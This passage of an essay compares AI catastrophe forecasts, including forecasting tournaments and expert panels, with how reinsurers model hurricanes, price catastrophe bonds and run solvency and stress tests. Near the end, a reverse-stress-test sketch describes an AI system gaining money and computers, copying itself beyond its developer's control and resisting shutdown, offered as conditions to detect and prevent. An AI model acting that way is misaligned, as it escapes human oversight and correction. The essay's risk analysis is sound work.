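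Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general views of how the world works. The sceptics thought the rapid extinction of a widespread species was improbable because the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. In effect, the two sides had chosen different reference classes, and no result due by 2030 could show which was right.

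The label "sceptic" can mislead. One member of that group wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. An insurer could not take that view, because the premium it charges depends on which number is right.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those outcomes with the groups' predictions. Both groups had badly underestimated how well AI would do on four well-known tests, the superforecasters by more.

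| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because they all reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly. If they were independent, multiplying together each row's ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters' would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the real weight of evidence is much smaller.

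The experts did worse on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts were more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

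The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-term accuracy was related to their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the forecasters' track record gives no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%.

In more recent comparisons, superforecasters have also tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. He found that his own numbers had also been too low, even though he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

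Faster AI progress raises the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, but by a limited amount. After the tournament, the institute asked participants what they would think if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour, arrived by 2070.

| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
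| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The figures with no assumption differ from the earlier ones because only some participants answered this survey. On these medians, a superforecaster who accepted being completely wrong about the speed of AI would move from about 0.2% to 1%, a large relative change that still leaves most of the gap. The rest of the gap is about what very capable AI would do and how well society would cope, and a mathematics test has almost no bearing on either. The gap shrinks more when the deadline is a century later, much as it did in the study of sceptics and worried experts.

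The extinction forecasts for 2030 won't help show which group forecasts better either. If humanity survives until then, that result will fit a forecast of 0.0001% and one of 0.02% almost equally well, favouring the lower figure by a factor of only 1.0002. The olympiad result alone favoured the experts by a factor of nearly four.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a larger group of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public, in what it calls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute first presented one early result, 23%, as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked them to predict how the panel itself would judge progress when the time came. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the difference,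 and the institute revised its wording.

By spring 2026 the superforecasters had largely caught up with the experts on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups put an 80% chance on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AI was still progressing faster than either group expected. In a survey that opened on 20 April, both groups expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. The record at the time was an hour and a half, and on 8 May METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

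The next survey, in May and June 2026, was about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
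| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best people) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption, the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In 2022, the AI specialists had put the 2050 figure at 5%. LEAP draws on a wider range of professions, so the lower figure does not mean experts have become less worried.

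The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. In 2022, superforecasters had instead given lower probabilities of disaster than the experts. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

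The experts' answers give two rough points on an exceedance curve for AI. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2050, a 62% chance of the smaller disaster corresponds to a return period of about 26 years, and a 2% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity corresponds to about 1,200 years. An insurer would want many points in between and a definition of the smaller disaster based on money alone, since an accident with 50 deaths may cost far less than $100 billion.

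Superforecasters have also forecast when AI will outperform them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that, in a survey published in February 2026, their median date for AI systems to beat them on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test, was 2028. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several systems were statistically level with them by July. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, had objected that the test compares AI with human forecasts made in 2024 and favours questions rich in data. In a separate contest in summer 2026, a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the difference was far too small to be significant.

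The institute now publishes AI systems' own forecasts of catastrophic risk. These are inexpensive to produce and can be updated constantly, but they have the same weakness as human forecasts. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how accuracy declines as questions become less ordinary.

### Percentages and odds

The experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, in which estimates fell almost a million-fold, was part of the tournament project. The institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of very unlikely events, then answered with "1 in X" odds, and their median was below 1 in 10 million.

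The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Either could have a large effect. A percentage scale encourages people to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. People mostly hear odds such as "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries, and a list of freak accidents may suggest that an answer of that size is expected. One reader, commenting on the institute's announcement, proposed separating the two effects by giving one group percentages with rare examples, such as death by lightning, and another group odds with everyday examples, such as the roll of a die.

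Neither answer can be treated as what the public really believes. Most respondents probably had only a feeling that extinction was unlikely, and they expressed it on the scale the question gave them.

It is unknown whether experts are as easily swayed. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are comfortable with probabilities. The 2030 forecasts give that some support. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so a percentage scale did not stop them from giving tiny numbers. A reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public would still matter a great deal. The institute lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its research priorities in *Input sought on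 next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

Until someone runs that test on specialists, a p(doom) of a few percent could partly reflect the format of the question. So could any small probability based only on judgement, including one an underwriter might get by asking AI experts. A person who means only "very unlikely" might give an annual probability of 1% or one in a million. For a policy that pays $1 billion, the expected annual loss is $10 million at the first probability and $1,000 at the second.

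## How reinsurers model and price hurricanes and earthquakes

Reinsurers estimate the chance of a very large hurricane or earthquake loss by simulating thousands of possible events and adding up what each would cost. They use judgement at several points, but they don't have to guess the overall probability directly. The method existed by the late 1980s, though most of the industry took little notice of it until Hurricane Andrew hit Florida on 24 August 1992.

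### Hurricane Andrew

Before Hurricane Andrew in 1992, insurers estimated their potential hurricane losses mainly from past claims and premiums. They did not track how much property they covered on the coast, where values were growing rapidly, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). Reinsurers asked their clients only for premium totals by state and type of policy (PropertyCasualty360, 2012). Those totals did not show how far the insured houses were from the coast.

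The years before Hurricane Andrew had also been unusually quiet. Verisk's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew* notes that no major hurricane had reached Florida for 17 years. Hurricane Hugo, which hit South Carolina in 1989, cost insurers only about $4 billion, and according to Insurance & Technology, people came to think no hurricane could cost more than $7 billion.

Karen Clark had founded the modelling firm AIR, whose hurricane model was five years old when Hurricane Andrew struck. The firm had about 30 clients, Clark recalls in Johnson's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017). After the storm, AIR faxed them a loss estimate of $13 billion. Reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage", an AIR executive told Business Insurance (2012), but the final losses were $15.5 billion. Eleven insurers became insolvent, and the storm drained the capital of about 30 more, according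 to AIR Worldwide.

Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, argued that the damage should not have surprised anyone. Andrew's strongest winds were nearly identical to Hugo's, by the estimates of the time. But Andrew hit Dade County, which had more than half as many people as South Carolina, which Hugo had hit. A similar storm on Long Island and New England, where one struck in 1938, could have cost more than $20 billion. Verisk, which now owns AIR, puts Andrew one category higher than Clark did, so stronger winds may explain part of the gap between the two losses. Clark's main point still holds, because insurers could learn almost nothing from Hugo's claims about what the same wind would do to Miami.

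### From a simulated storm to an exceedance curve

After Hurricane Andrew, reinsurers began asking for details of the property they were covering, and simulation models became standard. The models' basic structure has barely changed since. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (Gao, 2026) describes how modellers start with a few hundred historical storms and vary them to create tens of thousands of simulated ones. Each simulated storm has a track, a strength and a yearly probability, and the set should match what scientists know about how often storms of each strength reach each stretch of coast. For earthquakes, the set consists of possible ruptures on known faults and elsewhere.

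Verisk's catalogue covers 100,000 simulated years, according to its *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026). Each is best understood as a possible version of next year rather than a forecast for a distant one.

For each simulated storm, the model calculates the wind at every insured address, allowing for the storm's weakening over land. An earthquake model calculates the shaking, which depends on distance from the fault and on the soil. Each model then converts wind or shaking into damage, using a curve for each type of building that gives the share of its value a given force would destroy. Small errors in wind speed produce larger errors in damage. *Forecasting What Has Never Happened* (Nguyen and Orfanos, 2026) explains that above a threshold, wind damage rises roughly with the cube of gust speed, so a model that puts gusts at 45 metres a second when they are really 50 will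 understate the damage by about 27%.

Finally, the model applies the terms of each policy. If a gust destroys 20% of a $400,000 house whose owner pays the first $10,000 of any claim, the damage is $80,000 and the insurer pays $70,000. The model adds up these payments for every house to get the insurer's loss from that storm. After doing this for every storm in the set, it sorts the losses by size and adds up their probabilities, starting with the largest, to produce the exceedance curve.

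Dividing the calculation this way lets modellers check each part separately. They can compare simulated winds with readings from weather stations, and damage curves with claims from real storms, even if no storm has produced the total loss they are estimating.

### A worked example

A real event set is too long to work through by hand, so suppose an insurer faces only three independent events. It buys a reinsurance layer that pays up to $1 billion of the loss from any one event, after the insurer pays the first $1 billion.

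| Event | Yearly probability | Insurer's loss | Contribution to expected annual loss | Payment from the layer | Contribution to the layer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate hurricane | 1% | $500 million | $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| Severe hurricane | 0.5% | $1 billion | $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| Great earthquake | 0.1% | $4 billion | $4 million | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Total | | | $14 million | | $1 million |

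The chance that at least one event costs $500 million or more is about 1.6% a year, a return period of 63 years. For $1 billion or more, it is about 0.6% a year, a return period of 167 years. Only the earthquake costs more than $1 billion, so only it triggers the layer. The insurer pays the first $1 billion, the reinsurer pays the second, and the insurer pays the remaining $2 billion unless it has bought more cover.

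The payout depends on whether the layer covers each event or the year's total. If it covered the total, the losses from two hurricanes in the same year would be added together, reaching $1.5 billion and triggering a payment of $500 million. That should happen about once in 20,000 years, so it would add only $25,000 to the expected loss.

An error in the estimated cost of the severe hurricane would matter far more. If that hurricane would actually cost $1.2 billion, the layer would pay $200 million whenever it struck. At a yearly probability of 0.5%, that adds $1 million to the layer's expected annual loss, doubling it. By the cube rule, winds only about 6% stronger than the modeller assumed would cause an error of that size.

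### Why the price is so far above the expected loss

A reinsurer that charged $1 million a year for this layer would break even over many centuries, ignoring expenses. But it might have to pay $1 billion next year, and the investors who provide that money want a return on it. The reinsurer therefore charges an extra amount, called the risk load, for tying up their capital and for the chance that the $1 million estimate is wrong.

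Catastrophe bonds make the risk load easier to see because their prices are often public. Investors normally put up the full cover in advance, and the spread is the percentage they earn above a safe interest rate. A modelling firm estimates the bond's expected loss, also as a percentage of the amount invested.

Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, studied 115 bonds issued between 1998 and 2008, each covering a single type of disaster in one region. For US hurricanes and other windstorms they found that prices roughly followed a straight line:

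spread = 3.33% + 2.40 × expected loss

The layer's expected loss is $1 million, or 0.1% of $1 billion. If it covered US wind instead of an earthquake, the formula would give a spread of 3.57%, or $35.7 million a year, about 36 times the expected loss. The fixed 3.33% accounts for $33.3 million of this, which Bodoff and Gan interpret as the return investors require on capital they could lose. The other $2.4 million consists of the $1 million expected loss and $1.4 million that they think reflects uncertainty about the estimate. They acknowledge that this second interpretation is a conjecture, since investors' reasons cannot be inferred from prices alone.

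The same expected loss has a different price in each region:

| Disaster | Fitted formula | Price of the $1 billion layer if expected loss is 0.1% | Price if expected loss is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wind | 3.33% + 2.40 × expected loss | $35.7 million | $57.3 million |
| European wind | 1.61% + 2.49 × expected loss | $18.6 million | $41.0 million |
| California earthquake | 3.78% + 1.48 × expected loss | $39.3 million | $52.6 million |
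| Japanese earthquake | 2.28% + 1.85 × expected loss | $24.7 million | $41.3 million |

The fixed part is highest for US wind and California earthquakes, where insurers have the most property at risk. Investors in catastrophe bonds already hold a lot of those two risks, so if they bought another Florida bond and it lost money, several of their other bonds probably would too. They accept a lower return on a European storm bond because its losses would probably come in a different year.

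When a disaster is very unlikely, its probability has little effect on the price, because most of the premium pays for the capital. Doubling the US wind layer's expected loss from 0.1% to 0.2% adds $2.4 million, or 7%, to the price, so two underwriters whose estimates differ by a factor of two could still quote nearly the same premium.

A catastrophe bond that Mangrove, a Florida home insurer, issued in 2026 is an even more extreme case. Artemis' *Mangrove secures upsized $111m of reinsurance from debut Buttonwood Re cat bond* (2026) reports that one of its four parts, which covers individual storms, paid a spread of 5% on an expected loss of 1.10%. Another part, which covers the year's total losses, paid 6% on an expected loss of only 0.13%, or 46 times its expected loss. Artemis doesn't explain the difference, but investors may trust the model less for yearly totals.

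### Why a price is not a probability

Someone who read the layer's 3.57% spread as a probability would mistake a 1-in-1,000 loss for a 1-in-28 one. Dividing every spread by a standard ratio would not correct this, because the ratio of spread to expected loss changes from year to year. According to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), the average spread on newly issued bonds was 2.23 times the expected loss in the second quarter of 2021, 4.82 times in the same quarter of 2023, 3.14 times in 2025 and 2.29 times in 2026. The average spread in the second quarter of 2026 was 6.63%. Applying the 2023 ratio to that spread would give an expected loss of 1.4%, while the modelled figure was about 2.9%.

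According to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August* (2026), the average spread across all outstanding bonds fell from 6.07% to 5.05% in the year to the end of August 2026, even though the average modelled expected loss rose from 2.24% to 2.50%. The best explanation is strong investor demand. In the second quarter, 60 of the 70 bond tranches with full price data sold at a spread below the middle of the range first offered to investors.

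By early November, cat bond spreads were at their lowest since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). They usually fall in autumn, when most of the hurricane season has passed and investors face fewer storms. The 2026 Atlantic season was also the quietest since 1983 (Willard, 2026, *Cat bond issuance can reach $25bn in 2026*). In its 2026 report, Verisk warns that a year without a hurricane landfall can tempt insurers to lower prices and loosen terms, even though one quiet year is very weak evidence about the underlying risk. Insurers made a similar mistake before Hurricane Andrew.

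A bond's expected loss reflects both the chance of a loss and its size, so even this figure is not quite a probability. An expected loss of 2.5% could mean a 2.5% chance of losing everything or a 5% chance of losing half.

### When the model changes

In 2011 RMS, AIR's main competitor, released version 11 of its US hurricane model. RMS had studied billions of dollars of claims and concluded, among other things, that storms weaken more slowly inland than it had assumed. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011) reports that estimated losses rose by 20% to 100% for the portfolios RMS analysed, though estimates for some coastal areas fell. The broker Marsh thought the change could range from −50% to +300% in extreme cases, according to Leader's Edge (2011).

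AIR had also made large changes to its model the year before. That revision alone changed expected annual losses for clients of Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, by between −21% and +62%.

*The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011) reports that the 1-in-100-year loss rose by about 50% for the industry as a whole, but the average expected loss on hurricane catastrophe bonds doubled, because the bonds cover the most extreme losses. The rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded 11 bonds. Two identical bonds could now have different ratings only because one insurer had used RMS and the other AIR.

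Bond prices, however, did not change. The market's rule of thumb had been a spread of twice the expected loss plus 5 percentage points, or 7% for a bond with an expected loss of 1%. After the update, the same bond had an expected loss of 2% but still paid a spread of about 7%. Nakada infers that investors used the models to rank bonds by risk but set the overall level of prices some other way.

Nakada also calculated that a diversified investor needed a spread of only 3.5% for an expected loss of 1%, and 6% for an expected loss of 2%. On those figures, the old 7% spread was high enough even if the estimated loss doubled. But Nakada worked for RMS, which had an interest in persuading investors that its new model was right and that the bonds were still good value. Investors may also have preferred other firms' estimates, which had not doubled.

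### How firms adjust and combine models

Insurers rarely use a model's output unchanged. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) covers the largest commercial property and casualty insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda, a centre of the catastrophe business. These firms added an average of 11.9% to their modelled extreme losses in 2024, up from 6.6% in 2020. The addition allows for model errors, rising repair costs and hazards the model may not fully capture. More than half estimated how much to add, and the rest derived it analytically.

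The effect on a single reinsurance layer can be much larger than 11.9%. If the insurer in the worked example adds 12% to all three losses, the severe hurricane costs $1.12 billion and the layer pays $120 million of it. The layer's expected loss rises from $1 million to $1.6 million.

Firms also have to choose which hurricane frequency to assume. The North Atlantic has been in a warm phase since the mid-1990s, and warm seas tend to bring more severe hurricanes. In 2024, 74% of the Bermuda firms used a frequency based on this warm phase, and the other 26% used the long-term average. Hurricanes are among the best-studied disasters, yet professionals with the same records disagree about how often to expect them.

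A reinsurer can also run two models and average them. If one puts the chance of the great earthquake at 0.1% and the other at 0.2%, equal weights give the layer an expected loss of $1.5 million. In 2011, Nakada said that reinsurers commonly used two or three models, each with its own adjustment. The practice has become less common in Bermuda, where the share of firms using both AIR and RMS fell from 30% in 2023 to 13% in 2024, although 41% had also built their own model. Half used AIR alone. The regulator points out that if the commercial models underestimate losses, the whole industry could be short of capital. A shared model is therefore a kind of accumulation risk, since one error affects many firms at once.

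### What carries over to AI

AI researchers could borrow the event set by listing specific disasters, each with a yearly probability and a range of losses. The list might include a faulty update that stops thousands of companies' software at once, a cyberattack on a power grid, an engineered pandemic, and a permanent loss of control over AI. People could debate each disaster separately, as Carlsmith's reviewers did with the steps of his argument. The list would also cover the range of severity between an accident that kills 50 people and the end of humanity.

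Right after Hurricane Andrew, reinsurers started asking their clients what they had insured and where. Insurers could also do this for AI by asking how many of their customers depend on the same model. They can find this out without settling on a probability that the model will fail.

Hurricane modelers can draw on physics, but estimates of AI catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor objected, have neither a comparable theory nor a record of similar events behind them. Nguyen and Orfanos contrast equations of air and water, which can produce a storm stronger than any on record, with methods that only learn patterns from past data. They describe an experiment in which researchers removed every storm of category 3 or above from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. The model then failed to forecast category 5 storms. It did much better when the researchers removed strong storms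 only from the Atlantic data, because it had learned from strong storms in the Pacific.

Hurricane modellers also have many smaller losses to learn from. US insurers received about 3.5 million claims a year from severe thunderstorms between 2021 and 2025, according to Verisk's figures in the Artemis market report. Modellers can use these claims to learn how roofs and walls respond to wind, which helps them estimate hurricane damage. Small AI failures are also common, but a chatbot's mistakes may reveal little about an AI system that deliberately takes power, because the causes could be completely different. The evidence also dates quickly when AI companies replace their models every few months.

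RMS had both physics and insurance claims data to build its hurricane model on, yet one update to the model still doubled the expected loss on the average hurricane bond. The probabilities in an AI event set would need much wider margins than the 12% that Bermuda's insurers add to their hurricane and earthquake losses.

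## Solvency rules and stress tests

Insurers in the European Union must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Capital is what an insurer owns beyond what it expects to owe its policyholders. The requirement comes from the Solvency II rules, in force since 2016. The Solvency II directive defines it as the value at risk of the insurer's capital, at the 99.5% level, over the next twelve months. Britain now has its own version, Solvency UK, and Hymans Robertson's *Under Pressure* (2025) gives the same 1-in-200, one-year standard there.

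An insurer can calculate its capital requirement with its own model if its regulator approves. Like a catastrophe model, the insurer's model might simulate 100,000 versions of the coming year, but it would include share prices and interest rates as well as storms. It would then calculate how much capital the firm has left at the end of each year. The requirement is the 500th-largest fall in capital, because only 0.5% of the simulated years are as bad or worse.

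Other firms use a standard formula. They calculate a 1-in-200 loss separately for each type of risk, such as falling markets or unexpectedly high claims, and then combine the results. Two such losses rarely arrive in the same year, so the combined figure is smaller than the sum. For losses *A* and *B* with a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together), it is:

combined requirement = √(A² + B² + 2ρAB)

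Suppose an insurer could lose €300 million on its investments and €400 million on property and accident claims. The directive sets the correlation between these two risks at 0.25, so the insurer needs €557 million rather than €700 million. The €143 million difference comes entirely from that correlation.

Nobody can check whether the result is a 1-in-200 loss. A firm with a true annual risk of 1 in 200 would have a 61% chance of avoiding such a loss for a century, and a firm with twice the risk would have a 37% chance, so even a hundred good years would be weak evidence of which risk a firm faced. The 99.5% level is therefore a convention that reflects how often regulators will tolerate an insurer running out of capital and gives every firm the same target. Raising it to 99.99% would leave firms with even less data for estimating the loss, and the extra capital would make insurance more expensive.

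Switzerland instead uses tail value at risk, the average loss in the worst 1% of years. For the coastal insurer whose 1-in-200 loss was $200 million, that average is $370 million.

### Comparing the rule with p(doom)

A yearly chance of 0.5%, or 1 in 200, adds up to about 9.5% over 20 years. A p(doom) of 10% over 20 years is therefore very close to the insurers' standard. It works out to about 1 in 190 a year, assuming the risk is constant.

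Anyone who accepts that estimate cannot dismiss AI catastrophe as too unlikely to plan for, because the law already makes insurers prepare for slightly less likely losses. But the comparison depends on the time horizon. A p(doom) of 10% reaches the yearly 1-in-200 level only if it covers 21 years or less. The limit is about 10 years for 5% and about 57 years for 25%. A p(doom) of 10% over a century implies a yearly risk well below the range that the rule covers.

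The comparison does not make the 10% any more reliable. Insurers also could not prepare for extinction by holding more capital, because capital pays claims after a loss and extinction would leave nobody to pay. The 1-in-200 rule would be impossible to satisfy if applied literally, because with a 1-in-190 yearly chance of losing everything, a firm's 1-in-200 loss is everything it owns, however much capital it holds.

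Regulators tolerate a 0.5% annual chance of failure for a single insurer because its customers can move to another one and the economy carries on. That doesn't justify accepting the same risk of human extinction, because humanity has no replacement, which is a reason to want a much lower probability.

### Stress tests

In a stress test, each firm calculates how much it would lose in a specified disaster and whether it would survive. The calculation does not include the probability of the disaster.

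Lloyd's of London, a market in which many separate syndicates sell insurance, has long run stress tests called Realistic Disaster Scenarios. They include a hurricane hitting Miami, a Californian earthquake and a terrorist attack in Manhattan. Lloyd's describes the event and the damage, and each syndicate calculates its own loss before and after reinsurance. The damage from the Miami hurricane comes to more than $100 billion for the whole industry.

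Suppose a syndicate is responsible for 0.5% of a $100 billion loss, or $500 million, and its reinsurers owe it $400 million, leaving it with a loss of $100 million. If the reinsurers behind a quarter of the cover fail to pay, its loss doubles to $200 million. The syndicate can calculate this from its contracts without knowing how often hurricanes hit Miami.

Probability still affects the choice of scenario. The Bank of England describes the scenarios in its insurance tests as "severe but plausible", and deciding what is plausible requires a rough judgement about likelihood. But two people who disagree about whether a hurricane is a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-500 event can both use the test's result.

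### Why banks' tests failed before 2008

Stress tests are of little use if the scenarios are too mild. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, explained how banks had come to use such scenarios.

Banks adopted value at risk after the stock market crash of 1987, and stress tests spread after the hedge fund LTCM failed in 1998. In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how much prices usually vary. If daily price changes follow a bell curve, a loss of just 7.26 standard deviations should happen about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, so Haldane preferred the simpler explanation that the model was wrong.

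Many of the models relied on data from the decade before the crisis, which had been unusually calm. Over the long run, UK economic growth had varied about four times as much. Regulators required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year shock. The worst growth figure in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4%, but records going back to 1857 gave a 1-in-25-year figure of −3.8%. If the choice of records can make that much difference at 1 in 25, an insurer's estimate of its 1-in-200 loss must be much less certain.

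The errors were largest for the rarest losses. Haldane looked at put options, which work like insurance against a fall in share prices. A firm that set its prices in 2007 using data from the calm decade would have charged about 45% too little for cover against any fall from the current level, and nearly 90% too little for cover that paid out only after shares had halved.

Haldane called the underlying habit "disaster myopia". The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is, until they treat the probability as zero. He found the same habit among regulators, whose required tests had also relied too heavily on the calm years.

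Banks also misjudged how closely they were connected. Investments that had moved separately fell together in the crisis, and a trading partner's dealings with another firm could put a bank in danger. Haldane calculated that the typical UK bank's value at risk was about 40% higher when other banks were under stress too. The insurers' standard formula has the same weakness. If the correlation in the example rose from 0.25 to 1, the €143 million saving would disappear.

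Before the crisis, officials asked a group of banks why their stress scenarios were so mild. Haldane recalled one banker replying that there was "absolutely no incentive" to run severe ones, because in a shock that bad, staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Later, some banks told officials that a new test would take months to run. Haldane concluded that they were using stress tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks.

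The record of AI accidents is even shorter than the one that misled the banks, and it comes from weaker systems than the ones most p(doom) estimates are about. AI companies that test their own models may also have a reason to avoid severe scenarios, since a bad result could delay a product.

Haldane wanted the authorities to set extreme scenarios and have every bank run the same ones regularly. Later rounds of the tests would account for the banks' own reactions, because many banks selling assets at once would push prices down further. He also wanted executives to explain how they would respond, and favoured publishing the results.

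The Bank of England first tested the capital of the major UK banks in 2014, according to Cobden Partners, whose report criticised the programme for relying on flawed data and unreliable measures of risk. The Bank now publishes results for individual banks, for example in its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), and uses the tests to help set how much capital they hold. BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* reports that the Bank announced the first cut in banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis after tests showed that banks could withstand a crisis scenario. The cut is safe only if that scenario was severe enough, which passing the test cannot show.

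### The latest test of British insurers

In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises insurers, ran a live exercise much like the one Haldane had proposed. Over three weeks, 25 general insurers, which cover property, accidents and liability, had to respond to one disaster after another: a fall in financial markets, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes, hurricanes and a major UK windstorm. Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports the results, which the Bank published on 23 November.

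The market fall reduced the insurers' solvency coverage ratio (their capital divided by the 1-in-200 requirement) the most, from 183% to 158% for the whole group. No insurer fell below its own requirement. The Bank's 2025 test of life insurers produced a similar result. LCP's *Stress test shows ‘reassuring picture of resilience’ across bulk annuity insurers* reports a fall from 185% to 154% in the main scenario, and to 144% after a further shock.

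Reinsurance reduced the general insurers' losses from the insured disasters by about 72%, leaving them to pay about £28 of every £100 in claims. If reinsurers failed to pay a tenth of their share, the insurers would pay about £35.20, or 26% more. No single reinsurer was responsible for more than 10% of the group's losses from any one event, which makes a very large shortfall less likely. But some insurers shared their reinsurance with sister companies, and it was unclear how much would be left if several of the companies needed it at once.

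Most participants would also have exceeded their own risk limits without taking action. Their plans included borrowing and asking parent companies for money, but the exercise did not test whether the parents could afford to help in the same crisis. This omission matters because Haldane's analysis of 2008 showed how easily firms that rely on one another can get into trouble together.

The ransomware attack is the scenario closest to an AI disaster. Insurers' estimates of their losses varied considerably and relied heavily on professional judgement because there was little historical data. Several insurers could not get enough detail about which technology their customers depended on. The estimated losses were modest compared with those from the natural disasters before reinsurance but similar after it, which suggests that reinsurers would pay a smaller share of a cyber loss.

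Seers and Tinson (2026), in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*, report that insurers had already objected to the exercise's heavy reporting demands. The PRA has no plans for another test of general insurers before 2029, which is a long gap for any risk that depends on AI.

### Reverse stress tests

In a reverse stress test, a firm starts by assuming it has failed and works backwards to find what could cause the failure. Suppose the coastal insurer has $300 million of capital and no reinsurance. A $200 million storm would not ruin it, but a $500 million storm would. So would a $200 million storm in the same year as a $100 million loss on its investments. An insurer that tested storms and markets separately could miss that combination.

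The Bank of England expects insurers to run reverse stress tests as part of their regular assessments of risk and solvency. In November 2026, New Zealand's central bank published the results of a reverse stress test of life and health insurers. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *RBNZ Reverse Stress Test demonstrates resilience of insurers and improves risk management* (2026), only a combination of severe shocks pushed the insurers below their solvency requirements. This is less reassuring if one event could cause several of those shocks.

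The same method suits the study of AI catastrophe. Researchers could start with a permanent loss of human control and list what must have happened first. An AI system might have gained access to money and computers, copied itself outside its developer's control, and continued to operate after people tried to shut it down. Carlsmith's six premises are such a list, but he used them to calculate a probability. In a reverse stress test, researchers would use them to look for the conditions that are easiest to detect or prevent. Two researchers with p(doom)s of 1% and 50% might agree on those conditions and how to monitor them. The method's weakness is that it covers only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of.

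### Calls for AI stress tests

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee said in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority must run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would let financial regulators oversee the services that banks and insurers buy from them.

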